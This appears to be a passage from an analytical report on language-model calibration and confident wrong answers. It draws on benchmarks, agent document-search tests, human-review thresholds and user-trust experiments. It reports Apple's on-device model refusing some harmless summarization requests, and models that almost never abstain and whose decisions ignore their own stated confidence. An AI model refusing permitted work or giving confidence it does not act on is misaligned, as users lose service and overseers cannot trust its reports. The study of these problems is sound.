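Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, so at most 12.7% of its answers (0.103/0.81) were wrong with a confidence of 0.90 or higher. It got 24% of the questions wrong, so at least about 47% of its errors had a confidence below 0.90. The true share of confident errors is probably well under 12.7%, because right answers at moderate confidence also add to the Brier score.

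For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the limit is uninformative because it exceeds the model's overall error rate of 44.7%. A rough estimate is still possible because nearly all of the model's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. The estimate assumes that every answer had a confidence of either 25% or a single higher value between 90% and 100%, and that a quarter of the answers at 25% were right. Under these assumptions, the model's accuracy and Brier score imply that between 34% and 45% of all its answers were confident errors.

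Most of Flash-Lite's overconfidence came from the spatial puzzles and the questions about words in books. On the unknowable questions, models mostly recognized that they were guessing and stated about 25% confidence, and the stronger models were right more often than that. Flash-Lite is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it, so a later release date does not guarantee better calibration.

### Agents searching through documents

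*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* describes a test closer to office work. The model acts as a financial analyst and uses software tools to search and read a folder of invented documents, such as credit memos and committee minutes. Each question requires linking facts, such as finding which version of a fund's rules was in force on a given date and then the relevant clause. One leading model from each of six companies answered 41 questions three times with only the necessary documents in the folder (the "clean" condition) and three times with the full collection (the "buried" condition). The models gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

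The published counts for the buried condition are enough to calculate all three rates at a confidence threshold of 0.90. The counts exclude 14 wrong answers that had no numerical confidence.

| Model | Answers at 0.90 or above | Average confidence | Errors implied | Errors made | Error rate among confident answers | Share of all answers | Confident share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
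| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 0.984 | 1.9 | 22 | 18.6% | 17.9% | 85% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 101 | 0.974 | 2.6 | 22 | 21.8% | 17.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 0.990 | 1.0 | 21 | 20.4% | 18.4% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 | 0.935 | 5.3 | 9 | 11.1% | 7.6% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 | 0.931 | 5.9 | 7 | 8.2% | 5.7% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 | 0.940 | 4.6 | 5 | 6.6% | 4.1% | 16% |

Muse Spark and Qwen3.8-Max were equally accurate, with 32 wrong answers each, but 22 of Muse Spark's wrong answers had a confidence of 0.90 or more, compared with five of Qwen's. A person who checked only the answers below 0.90 would have missed most of Muse Spark's mistakes and few of Qwen's.

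The audit's headline figure, the confident share of errors, uses a lower threshold of 0.80. Across the six models, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) were given with at least that much confidence. The models gave 659 answers with confidence of 0.80 or above, and 18% of them were wrong. The stated confidences implied about 35 errors, less than a third of the actual 120.

However, many of the 120 were probably not errors. The marking program accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or a listed variant, so it rejected "$8.4M" where the reference was "$8.4 million". Two of the 41 questions were also faulty. After a provisional re-marking, done largely by software, the share of errors that were confident fell from 72% to about 50%.

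That fall implies a much larger drop in the number of confident errors. Under the original marking, 47 wrong answers had a confidence below 0.80. If re-marking only removed errors, at most 47 remained below that threshold, and a share of 50% means that at most 47 remained at or above it. The error rate among answers at 0.80 or above was then at most about 7%, compared with the 5% implied by the stated confidences. By this estimate, the six models as a group were only slightly overconfident, though one or two may still have been badly so. The re-marking was also a little too lenient. A person reviewed 34 answers that the software had changed from wrong to right and found that four of the changes were mistaken.

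The 123 answers also carry less information than answers to 123 different questions would, because they come from three attempts at each of 41 questions, and attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

### A model that runs on the device

Apple lets other companies' apps use a language model of about three billion parameters that runs on the user's device. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested it on 2,900 factual questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions. They asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and counted an answer as confident at 80 or above.

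The model's average confidence was 0.988, and 67.9% of all its answers were both wrong and confident. Its ECE was 0.701, so if it was overconfident throughout, its accuracy was about 29% and roughly 95% of its errors were confident. Its stated confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47, where 0.50 is chance).

Confident errors made up 66.0% of all answers for Gemma 3 4B, 54.3% for Ministral 3B and 35.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, three open models of similar size. None had an AUROC above 0.52. These error rates are probably somewhat high, because the marking rule required answers to match a reference exactly after minor clean-up.

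Apple's model gave a confident answer to 69.1% of 110 questions that rest on a false assumption, such as one about a property of something that does not exist. The other three models did so for between 7.3% and 26.4% of the questions. Apple's model did decline other requests, including 18.4% of requests to summarize a set of harmless texts, none of which the other three refused.

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether confident errors look different from confident right answers. They measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging words and stated confidence, in 3,019 confident answers, of which 2,161 were wrong. A classifier trained on these features reached an AUROC of only 0.55. This is good evidence that the text of an answer gives few clues to whether it is right, although someone who knows the subject has other ways to spot a mistake.

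### Confidence crowded near 100%

When a model gives nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, its error rate among confident answers is roughly its overall error rate, which depends on how hard the questions are.

In the clean condition of the document test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 0.90 or more, with an average of 0.985, but got only 82.9% of them right. On a quiz about reading charts, its average confidence was 0.979 and its accuracy was 97.1%. Its confidence barely changed between the two tests, so it was almost perfectly calibrated on the easier chart quiz and overconfident by nearly 16 points on the document test. A developer who had tried only the chart quiz would not have seen this overconfidence.

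Raising the threshold doesn't help with such a model, because nearly all its answers pass. Qwen3.8-Max, by contrast, gave fewer high-confidence answers when the test buried the evidence among other documents. Its overall error rate doubled from 13% to 26%, but the number of answers with a confidence of 0.90 or more fell from 105 to 76, and the error rate among those answers rose only from 4.8% to 6.6%. Its stated confidence was therefore still useful as a filter, even though Qwen was no more accurate overall than Muse Spark.

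Crowding may also come from how testers ask for confidence. In the twelve-model benchmark, asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each greatly reduced Llama 3.3's overconfidence. The document test and the test of Apple's model each asked for one answer and one confidence number, as most app developers would.

### Detecting errors by asking again

If a model's stated confidence carries no information, a tester can ask the same question several times with some randomness in the model's choice of words. An answer that changes between attempts is probably a guess. Pandey and colleagues tried this on Apple's model, drawing five answers to each question and withholding the answer if too few agreed.

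On 103 trivia questions, resampling cut confident errors from 59 (57.3% of all questions) to five (4.9%). But it also withheld 20 of the 44 right answers, leaving only 29 answers in total. Five of those 29 were wrong, an error rate of 17%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 36%. This was a large improvement, but the accepted answers were still too unreliable to use without checking.

The model repeated the five remaining errors. Two studies from 2025 suggest that such errors are common and can make up a greater share of all errors in larger models.

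Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA. They measured confidence in five ways, including the share of repeated attempts that gave the same answer. They labelled a wrong answer a "delusion" if its confidence was higher than the model's average confidence on its right answers. The table gives their results for the repeated-attempts measure. Its last column is the error rate that would remain if a filter withheld only the wrong answers that were not delusions.

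| Model | Wrong answers | Delusions as a share of errors | Delusions as a share of all answers | Lowest error rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 20.1% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 53.2% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 32.1% | 12.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7% | 41.9% | 10.4% | 12.1% |

In both families, the larger model made fewer errors but repeated a larger share of them consistently. For Llama 3.3 70B, resampling at this level could at best cut the error rate from 17.4% to 10.1%. A real filter would do worse because it would also withhold the many right answers that fall below the average. The comparison between sizes needs some caution because each model had its own threshold. When Xu and colleagues measured confidence by token probability instead, confident errors still made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes,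 but the increase was smaller, and confident errors fell as a share of all answers.

Combining methods helped only partly. Delusions still made up 44.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's errors when a wrong answer had to exceed the average on three measures at once to count as a delusion. In experiments with synthetic data, Xu and colleagues also found that delusions became more common when the training data contained more false statements and when those statements agreed with one another. One plausible cause is that a model trained on the same mistake many times repeats it consistently.

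### Errors on questions the model can answer

Repeated falsehoods in the training data do not explain errors on questions that a model normally answers correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for these in open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Ask a trivia question six times and keep it only if the model answers correctly every time.
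2. Ask it again after a different introduction. One introduction comes from a child who wants help with a school project. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, who are taking a test, and it contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. If the answer is now wrong, measure the model's certainty in it.

One study measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by how much the meaning of the answer varied over repeated attempts. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold, although the models had shown they could answer the questions.

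Some of these thresholds were low. For Mistral 7B, the threshold was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. The version trained to follow instructions was more confident when wrong, with about 20% of its errors at 0.9 or above. The token probability result fits a pattern others have observed, in which training a raw language model to be an assistant worsens its calibration.

Simhi and colleagues then tested whether the confident errors were random. They compared the questions that produced confident errors under each of the two introductions, dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. With token probability as the measure of confidence, the overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random selections of errors. Some questions therefore tend to produce confident errors even when the surrounding text changes.

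Of the three filters Simhi and colleagues tried, the one based on how much repeated answers varied left the most errors in place. This seems to conflict with the results for Apple's model, where resampling worked far better than anything else. But Pandey and colleagues compared resampling with stated confidence, which was almost constant, while Simhi and colleagues compared it with token probabilities, which Apple does not let developers see. Simhi and colleagues also selected their errors from questions the models knew, whereas small models get most trivia questions wrong because they don't know the answer. Resampling catches those errors well because a model that doesn't know the answer tends to guess differently each time.

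### Small disturbances

Another way to look for weak answers is to disturb the input slightly. If a confident error were fragile, rewording the question or adding a little noise would change it more easily than it would change a right answer. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, argues that a wrong answer can also be stable, and illustrates this with a simple system whose state $z$ changes at each step according to

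$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + b + \text{noise}.$$

In one dimension, with $A = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the state settles at 2 when there is no noise. If something pushes it to 3, it moves back toward 2, first to 2.5 and then to 2.25. If the right answer corresponds to a state below 0, the system returns to the wrong answer after every small push, and a stability test would not detect the error. Okutomi offers the equation as an analogy and doesn't claim that language models work this way.

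GPT-4.1 mini first answered 532 yes/no questions on 11 subjects and stated the probability that each answer was correct. It got 36.1% of them wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, confident errors made up 21.1% of all answers, or about 58% of the errors. When the prompt let the model decline questions that were too vague, confident errors fell to 2.8% of all questions, but correct answers also fell from 63.9% to 31.8%.

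Okutomi then ran 40 of the questions that GPT-4.1 mini had got confidently wrong, and 40 that it had got confidently right, through three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. The test added a little random noise to each model's internal representation of the question and measured how far the model's internal state moved. The movement was nearly the same for both groups, for example 17.1 and 16.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Rewording a smaller set of questions gave the same result.

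This is weak evidence for stable errors. The experiment grouped questions by GPT-4.1 mini's answers, and the open models may have answered them differently, so it did not test any model on its own confident errors. With only 40 questions in each group, it could also have missed a moderate difference. For Llama, the 95% interval reaches a difference of 1.28, more than half a standard deviation. The probe also measured movement in the internal state, whereas a practical filter would check whether the answer changed. The overlap that Simhi and colleagues found between two introductions is better evidence that some confident errors persist when the wording changes.

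### Attention heads

If confident errors had their own source inside a model, a developer could remove it. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a source among attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions.

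The method puts an adjustable gate on each head, from 0 (off) to 1 (on). For each group of answers, such as the confident wrong ones, it tunes the gates so that the model reproduces those answers with as few heads as possible. The heads that stay on seem necessary for that group. The method then switches off a few heads, usually six to eight, for every question. It picks them from the heads tied to confident errors and from those that the confident right answers do not need.

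On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the method gave Llama 3.1 8B an ECE of 0.049, compared with 0.057 after temperature scaling. It gave similar improvements on most of the other tests, usually without loss of accuracy.

The results do not show that the heads associated with confident errors cause them. When Ren and colleagues switched off only those heads, the model's accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Switching off the same number of random heads reduced it to 21%. If the selected heads had mainly produced confident errors, removing them should have reduced accuracy less than removing random heads. Ren and colleagues also set the threshold for a confident answer at only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the ECE was 0.070, worse than after temperature scaling.

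### Evidence from larger models

The experiments with noise and attention heads need access to a model's internal workings, and they used models of at most nine billion parameters. Xu and colleagues found that the larger models repeated a greater share of their mistakes, which suggests that findings from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Resampling doesn't need internal access, so testers could measure repeated confident errors in commercial models by asking each question several times.

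Asking a different model is another option, and the document test gives some idea of how well it would work. A model failed a question if most of its three attempts were wrong. Of the questions that at least one of the six models failed, 47% were failed by four or more under the original marks, and 14% after the provisional re-marking. Models from different companies therefore tend to fail on the same questions, but less often than the original marks suggested. Comparing answers could also catch some of these shared failures, because two models that are both wrong may give different answers.

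## What confident errors do to people who rely on the answers

An organization that cannot check every answer can have people review only those whose confidence falls below a threshold. Any error above the threshold then reaches users without review.

Suppose reviewers check every answer with confidence below 0.90 and correct every mistake they find. For each of the two invented models, they check 700 of the 1,000 answers, leaving 21 errors from model A and 51 from model B. If they also check the answers at 0.90, they read 900 answers per model and leave one error from A and 31 from B. The gap stays at 30 because A's 30 extra errors are at 0.60, where almost any review would catch them, while B's are at 0.99, where reviewers would catch them all only by checking every answer.

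Real reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, counts the errors left after human review as a separate loss and proposes measuring how often reviewers approve answers that are known to be wrong. If reviewers miss a share $m$ of the errors they see, $21 + 250m$ errors remain for model A and $51 + 220m$ for model B, so model A has $30(1-m)$ fewer. Reviewers who miss one error in five leave 71 errors for model A and 95 for model B. Reviewers who approve everything leave 271 for both, so where the errors were on the confidence scale no longer affects how many remain.

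When people can review only some of a model's answers, they also tend to check the wrong answers that are easiest to spot. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, compared ways of choosing which 10% to 30% of answers to review. For models that give wrong answers confidently, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state found more errors than any method based on the model's output. The classifier had no overall advantage on Llama 3.1 8B, whose output was already informative. But a two-stage method that used 80% of the reviews on Llama's visibly uncertain answers caught only 16% of the confident errors, compared with 26% for the classifier alone.

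### Review by confidence in practice

In Texas, a scoring program's confidence helps decide which written school test answers people grade. In spring 2024 the program graded 9.69 million answers from the state's reading and language arts tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The program estimates its confidence that a human scorer would give the same score. Answers below the 10th percentile of confidence go to people, whose score is final. The program alone scored 72.2% of the answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency would need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers that year, after hiring about 6,000 in 2023.

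Sending the least confident answers to people cannot catch confidently wrong scores, but two of the state's other rules can. One sends about 10% of answers to people at random, and the other sends answers with unusual vocabulary or patterns to expert scorers. The random check covers nearly a million answers, enough to find quite rare errors on each of the 24 questions. A 10% check of the 300 answers that models A and B gave at 0.90 or above would cover only 30 answers and find about two errors for A and five for B, too few to tell the models apart reliably.

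The Texas Education Agency found that the program did poorly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that the confidence values identify hard cases. It also reports that every question met its performance criteria on the full random sample. That sample includes answers at all confidence levels, so it is better evidence about the program's scores on average than about its confident scores. A student with a confidently wrong score depends on an adult to object. Under the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a school district can request a human rescore for a fee, which the agency waives if the score changes.

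The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a fixed confidence threshold instead of a percentile. Its software uses written accounts of workplace injuries to assign codes for details such as the worker's occupation, but only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The software assigned 26% of the occupation codes for 2014, and by 2019 the bureau had extended it to all six of its coding tasks. If a model becomes more overconfident, more of its answers pass a fixed threshold and people check fewer of them, while a percentile keeps the amount of review the same.

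A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be a poor guide to which answers a program should accept. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared several scores in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, using answers from one two-billion-parameter model. About 81% of the answers were right, and nearly all the questions asked for a fact stated in a given passage. When the target was 95% accuracy among accepted answers, a program using a score with an ECE of 0.07 could accept only 0.5% of the answers. Using a classifier trained on the model's internal state, it could accept 62.1%, even though the classifier's ECE was higher, at 0.22.

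The classifier's high ECE came at least partly from underconfidence. Its published accuracy figures imply that slightly more than half of the answers it rated below 0.5 were right. This did little harm because the threshold was based on measured accuracy and could be set lower. The model's own stated confidence, which also had an ECE of 0.07, took only eight distinct values over 10,705 answers, so no threshold could separate a large accurate group from the rest.

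### Trust after confident errors

Discovering a confident error can also make people distrust later answers that are right. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. In each of 60 rounds, a participant saw a question with a simulated AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't look up the answers.

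A control group saw only ordinary rounds. Two other groups saw ten ordinary rounds, then five bad ones, then 45 ordinary ones. In the bad rounds, one group saw wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, and the other saw right answers given with 10% to 40% confidence.

People who had seen confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. After the bad rounds, the control group earned 5.2 cents per round, the group that had seen unconfident right answers earned 4.2, and the group that had seen confident errors earned 4.0. Confident errors also lowered bets more than unconfident right answers did. The experiment supports the view that confident errors do more damage, but they reduced earnings by only 0.2 cents more per round than unconfident right answers, which reduced them by 1 cent.

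A further experiment varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors shown | Total earnings from round 19 on | Change in average bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | – |
| 1 | 188¢ | −0.5¢ (may be chance) |
| 3 | 193¢ | −0.8¢ |
| 5 | 158¢ | −1.4¢ |
| 7 | 147¢ | −1.2¢ |
| 9 | 118¢ | −0.9¢ |

One confident error had no clear effect on bets. After five, people recovered their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they kept betting less even after the AI was behaving normally again. Distrust in one subject also affected bets on the other. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other.

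The design probably exaggerates the effect. In the ordinary rounds, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call calibrated, right answers had a confidence between 45% and 85% and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. Every answer above 55% was therefore right, and participants could learn this rule before the AI broke it several times in a row. People who use real models see occasional confident errors among many right answers, so each error surprises them less.

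### When people do not notice

Unlike participants in the betting game, the 126 people studied in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did not learn the correct answer after each round. They chose which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups of participants, and only its average confidence differed.

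| Average confidence | Advice adopted | People who noticed the miscalibration | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 28.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | – | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 26.2% | 7.2 points |

These results are the best evidence against prioritizing confident errors. Underconfidence did about as much harm as overconfidence of the same size, and the 0.7-point difference between the two groups is well within chance. People with the underconfident AI rejected more good advice, and people with the overconfident one accepted more bad advice. Expected calibration error (ECE), which treats the two directions alike, would have predicted the harm well.

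In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each photo. About three-quarters now recognized the miscalibration. But they also lost trust in the AI's accuracy, which had not changed, and rejected more of its good advice. Their collaboration with the AI did not improve, so telling people about miscalibration is a poor substitute for fixing the confidence values.

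The first experiment also bears on the objection that people ignore confidence numbers, because participants followed the numbers closely even though the AI's accuracy was the same in every group. In the betting game, past experience mattered more than the displayed confidence. In a statistical model that Dhuliawala and colleagues fitted to the bets, a person's average previous bet accounted for 63% of the predictive importance and the displayed confidence for 31%.

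### Answers without a number

Most people who use a chatbot see only the wording of its answer, not a confidence value. Besides the error rates for strongly worded answers reported earlier, Rathi and colleagues measured how people respond to such wording. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

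People relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time, ranging from 54.5% in French to 78.9% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiply this rate by the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong to estimate how often a person would accept a confident error. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7.5% of strongly worded answers in English and 11.7% in Japanese. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is 25.2% in English and 55.0% in Japanese.

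Multiplying the two rates assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That is reasonable when they cannot judge the answer, but someone who knows the subject would reject some errors. The rates also come from different questions, geography trivia for the people and exam questions for the models. Relying on a strongly worded GPT-4o answer can be sensible, since about 89% of its strongly worded English answers were right.

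The study also found that the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on one in English, so a hedge that would lead an English reader to look up the answer may not do so in Japanese. Earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely even more on plain answers, with no expression of certainty, than on emphatic ones. For such readers, an unhedged wrong answer acts as a confident error, whatever the model's internal confidence.

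Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how plain wrong answers affect people. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not count as sensible delegation.

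In one experiment, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions and people with it declined 3%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that asked people how sure they were, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. People who consulted the AI answered more questions and still got fewer right, so some must have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right.

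Small financial stakes helped only partly. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, and some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among these participants, those with the advice declined to answer 7% of questions, got 14% right and got 79% wrong. Those without it declined 39%, got 27% right and got 34% wrong. By these figures, the average person lost about 39 cents over six questions with the advice and about 4 cents without it.

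The experiments show how readily people adopt an answer they cannot check. They do not show how a typical AI affects accuracy, because a model that was usually right would have improved the results of people who followed it. Participants also saw no confidence values, so it is unclear whether low ones would have led them to answer "I don't know" again.

### Models that do not act on their own confidence

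A model could protect people by declining to answer when it is unsure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. The prompts included scoring rules of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure.

The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 0.67. At penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 0.91, its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

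When an outside program applied the threshold to the stated confidence, GPT-5 mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models in the test, which date from 2025, still scored below zero, the score for never answering. With the threshold enforced, models lose points only for wrong answers at or above it, so on these very hard questions their confident errors lost more points than their accepted right answers earned.

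### Costs and stakes

Underconfidence and overconfidence did equal harm in the city experiment partly because rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice each lost a participant one photo. The betting game also had equal gains and losses, and Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for a task such as cancer detection, where a misdiagnosis is worse than a manual check by a doctor.

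Unequal costs favour the case for confident errors. Let a check cost $k$ and an accepted error cost $L$, as before, and let $p$ be the true probability that an answer is right. Overconfidence leads a program to accept answers that it should have sent to a person, and underconfidence leads it to send answers that it should have accepted. The extra expected cost per answer is

$$(1-p)L - k \;\leq\; L - k \quad \text{(overconfidence)}, \qquad k - (1-p)L \;\leq\; k \quad \text{(underconfidence)}.$$

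At the earlier prices of \$2 for a check and \$200 for an error, overconfidence can waste up to \$198 on one answer and underconfidence at most \$2. Accepting model B's 100 answers at 0.99 confidence costs \$6,000 more than checking them. If a model gave 100 answers at 0.70 confidence and all were right, it would be as underconfident as model B is overconfident, but checking its answers would waste only \$200. If an error cost only twice as much as a check, the maximum waste per answer would be the same in both directions.

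Confident errors therefore deserve priority when people use confidence to decide which answers to check, accepting an error is much worse than having to check an answer, and reviewers catch most of the errors they see. If reviewers miss many errors, those below the confidence threshold get through too. When people read every answer and weigh its confidence, as in the city experiment, underconfidence can matter just as much. When they see no confidence scores and check nothing, the overall error rate matters more than how errors are distributed across confidence levels.

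The cost of an error also varies by question, and confidence does not measure it. If a check costs \$2, the right threshold is 0.90 when an error costs \$20 and 0.999 when it costs \$2,000. A program that used 0.90 for both would check too few answers to the \$2,000 questions. A wrong answer at 0.89 on one of those questions, if a reviewer missed it, would also do more harm than several wrong answers at 0.99 on \$20 questions. Alves and Vermeersch likewise advise raising the accuracy target as errors become more costly.

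A low error rate among accepted answers can hide errors on important cases, because the easy cases are often also the unimportant ones. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a model that looks for audit risks in company filings. Of 310 filings, it sent 52 to people and handled 258 automatically, making five errors on those 258 (1.94%). All 182 filings that it automatically cleared of risk were right, so all five errors were among the other 76, an error rate of 6.6%.

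*DelistBench* (2026) tests models that search the web to complete a database of corporate events. Gemini 3.6 Flash's automatically accepted records made up 72.7% of the test and had an error rate of 3.7%, but most of them were negatives, where there was no event to record. Across the models tested, between 2.1% and 18.9% of the positive records were accepted automatically, and between 44.4% and 70.6% of those were wrong. The paper recommends accepting low-risk negatives automatically and doing extra verification on ambiguous records and on every record a model marks as positive.
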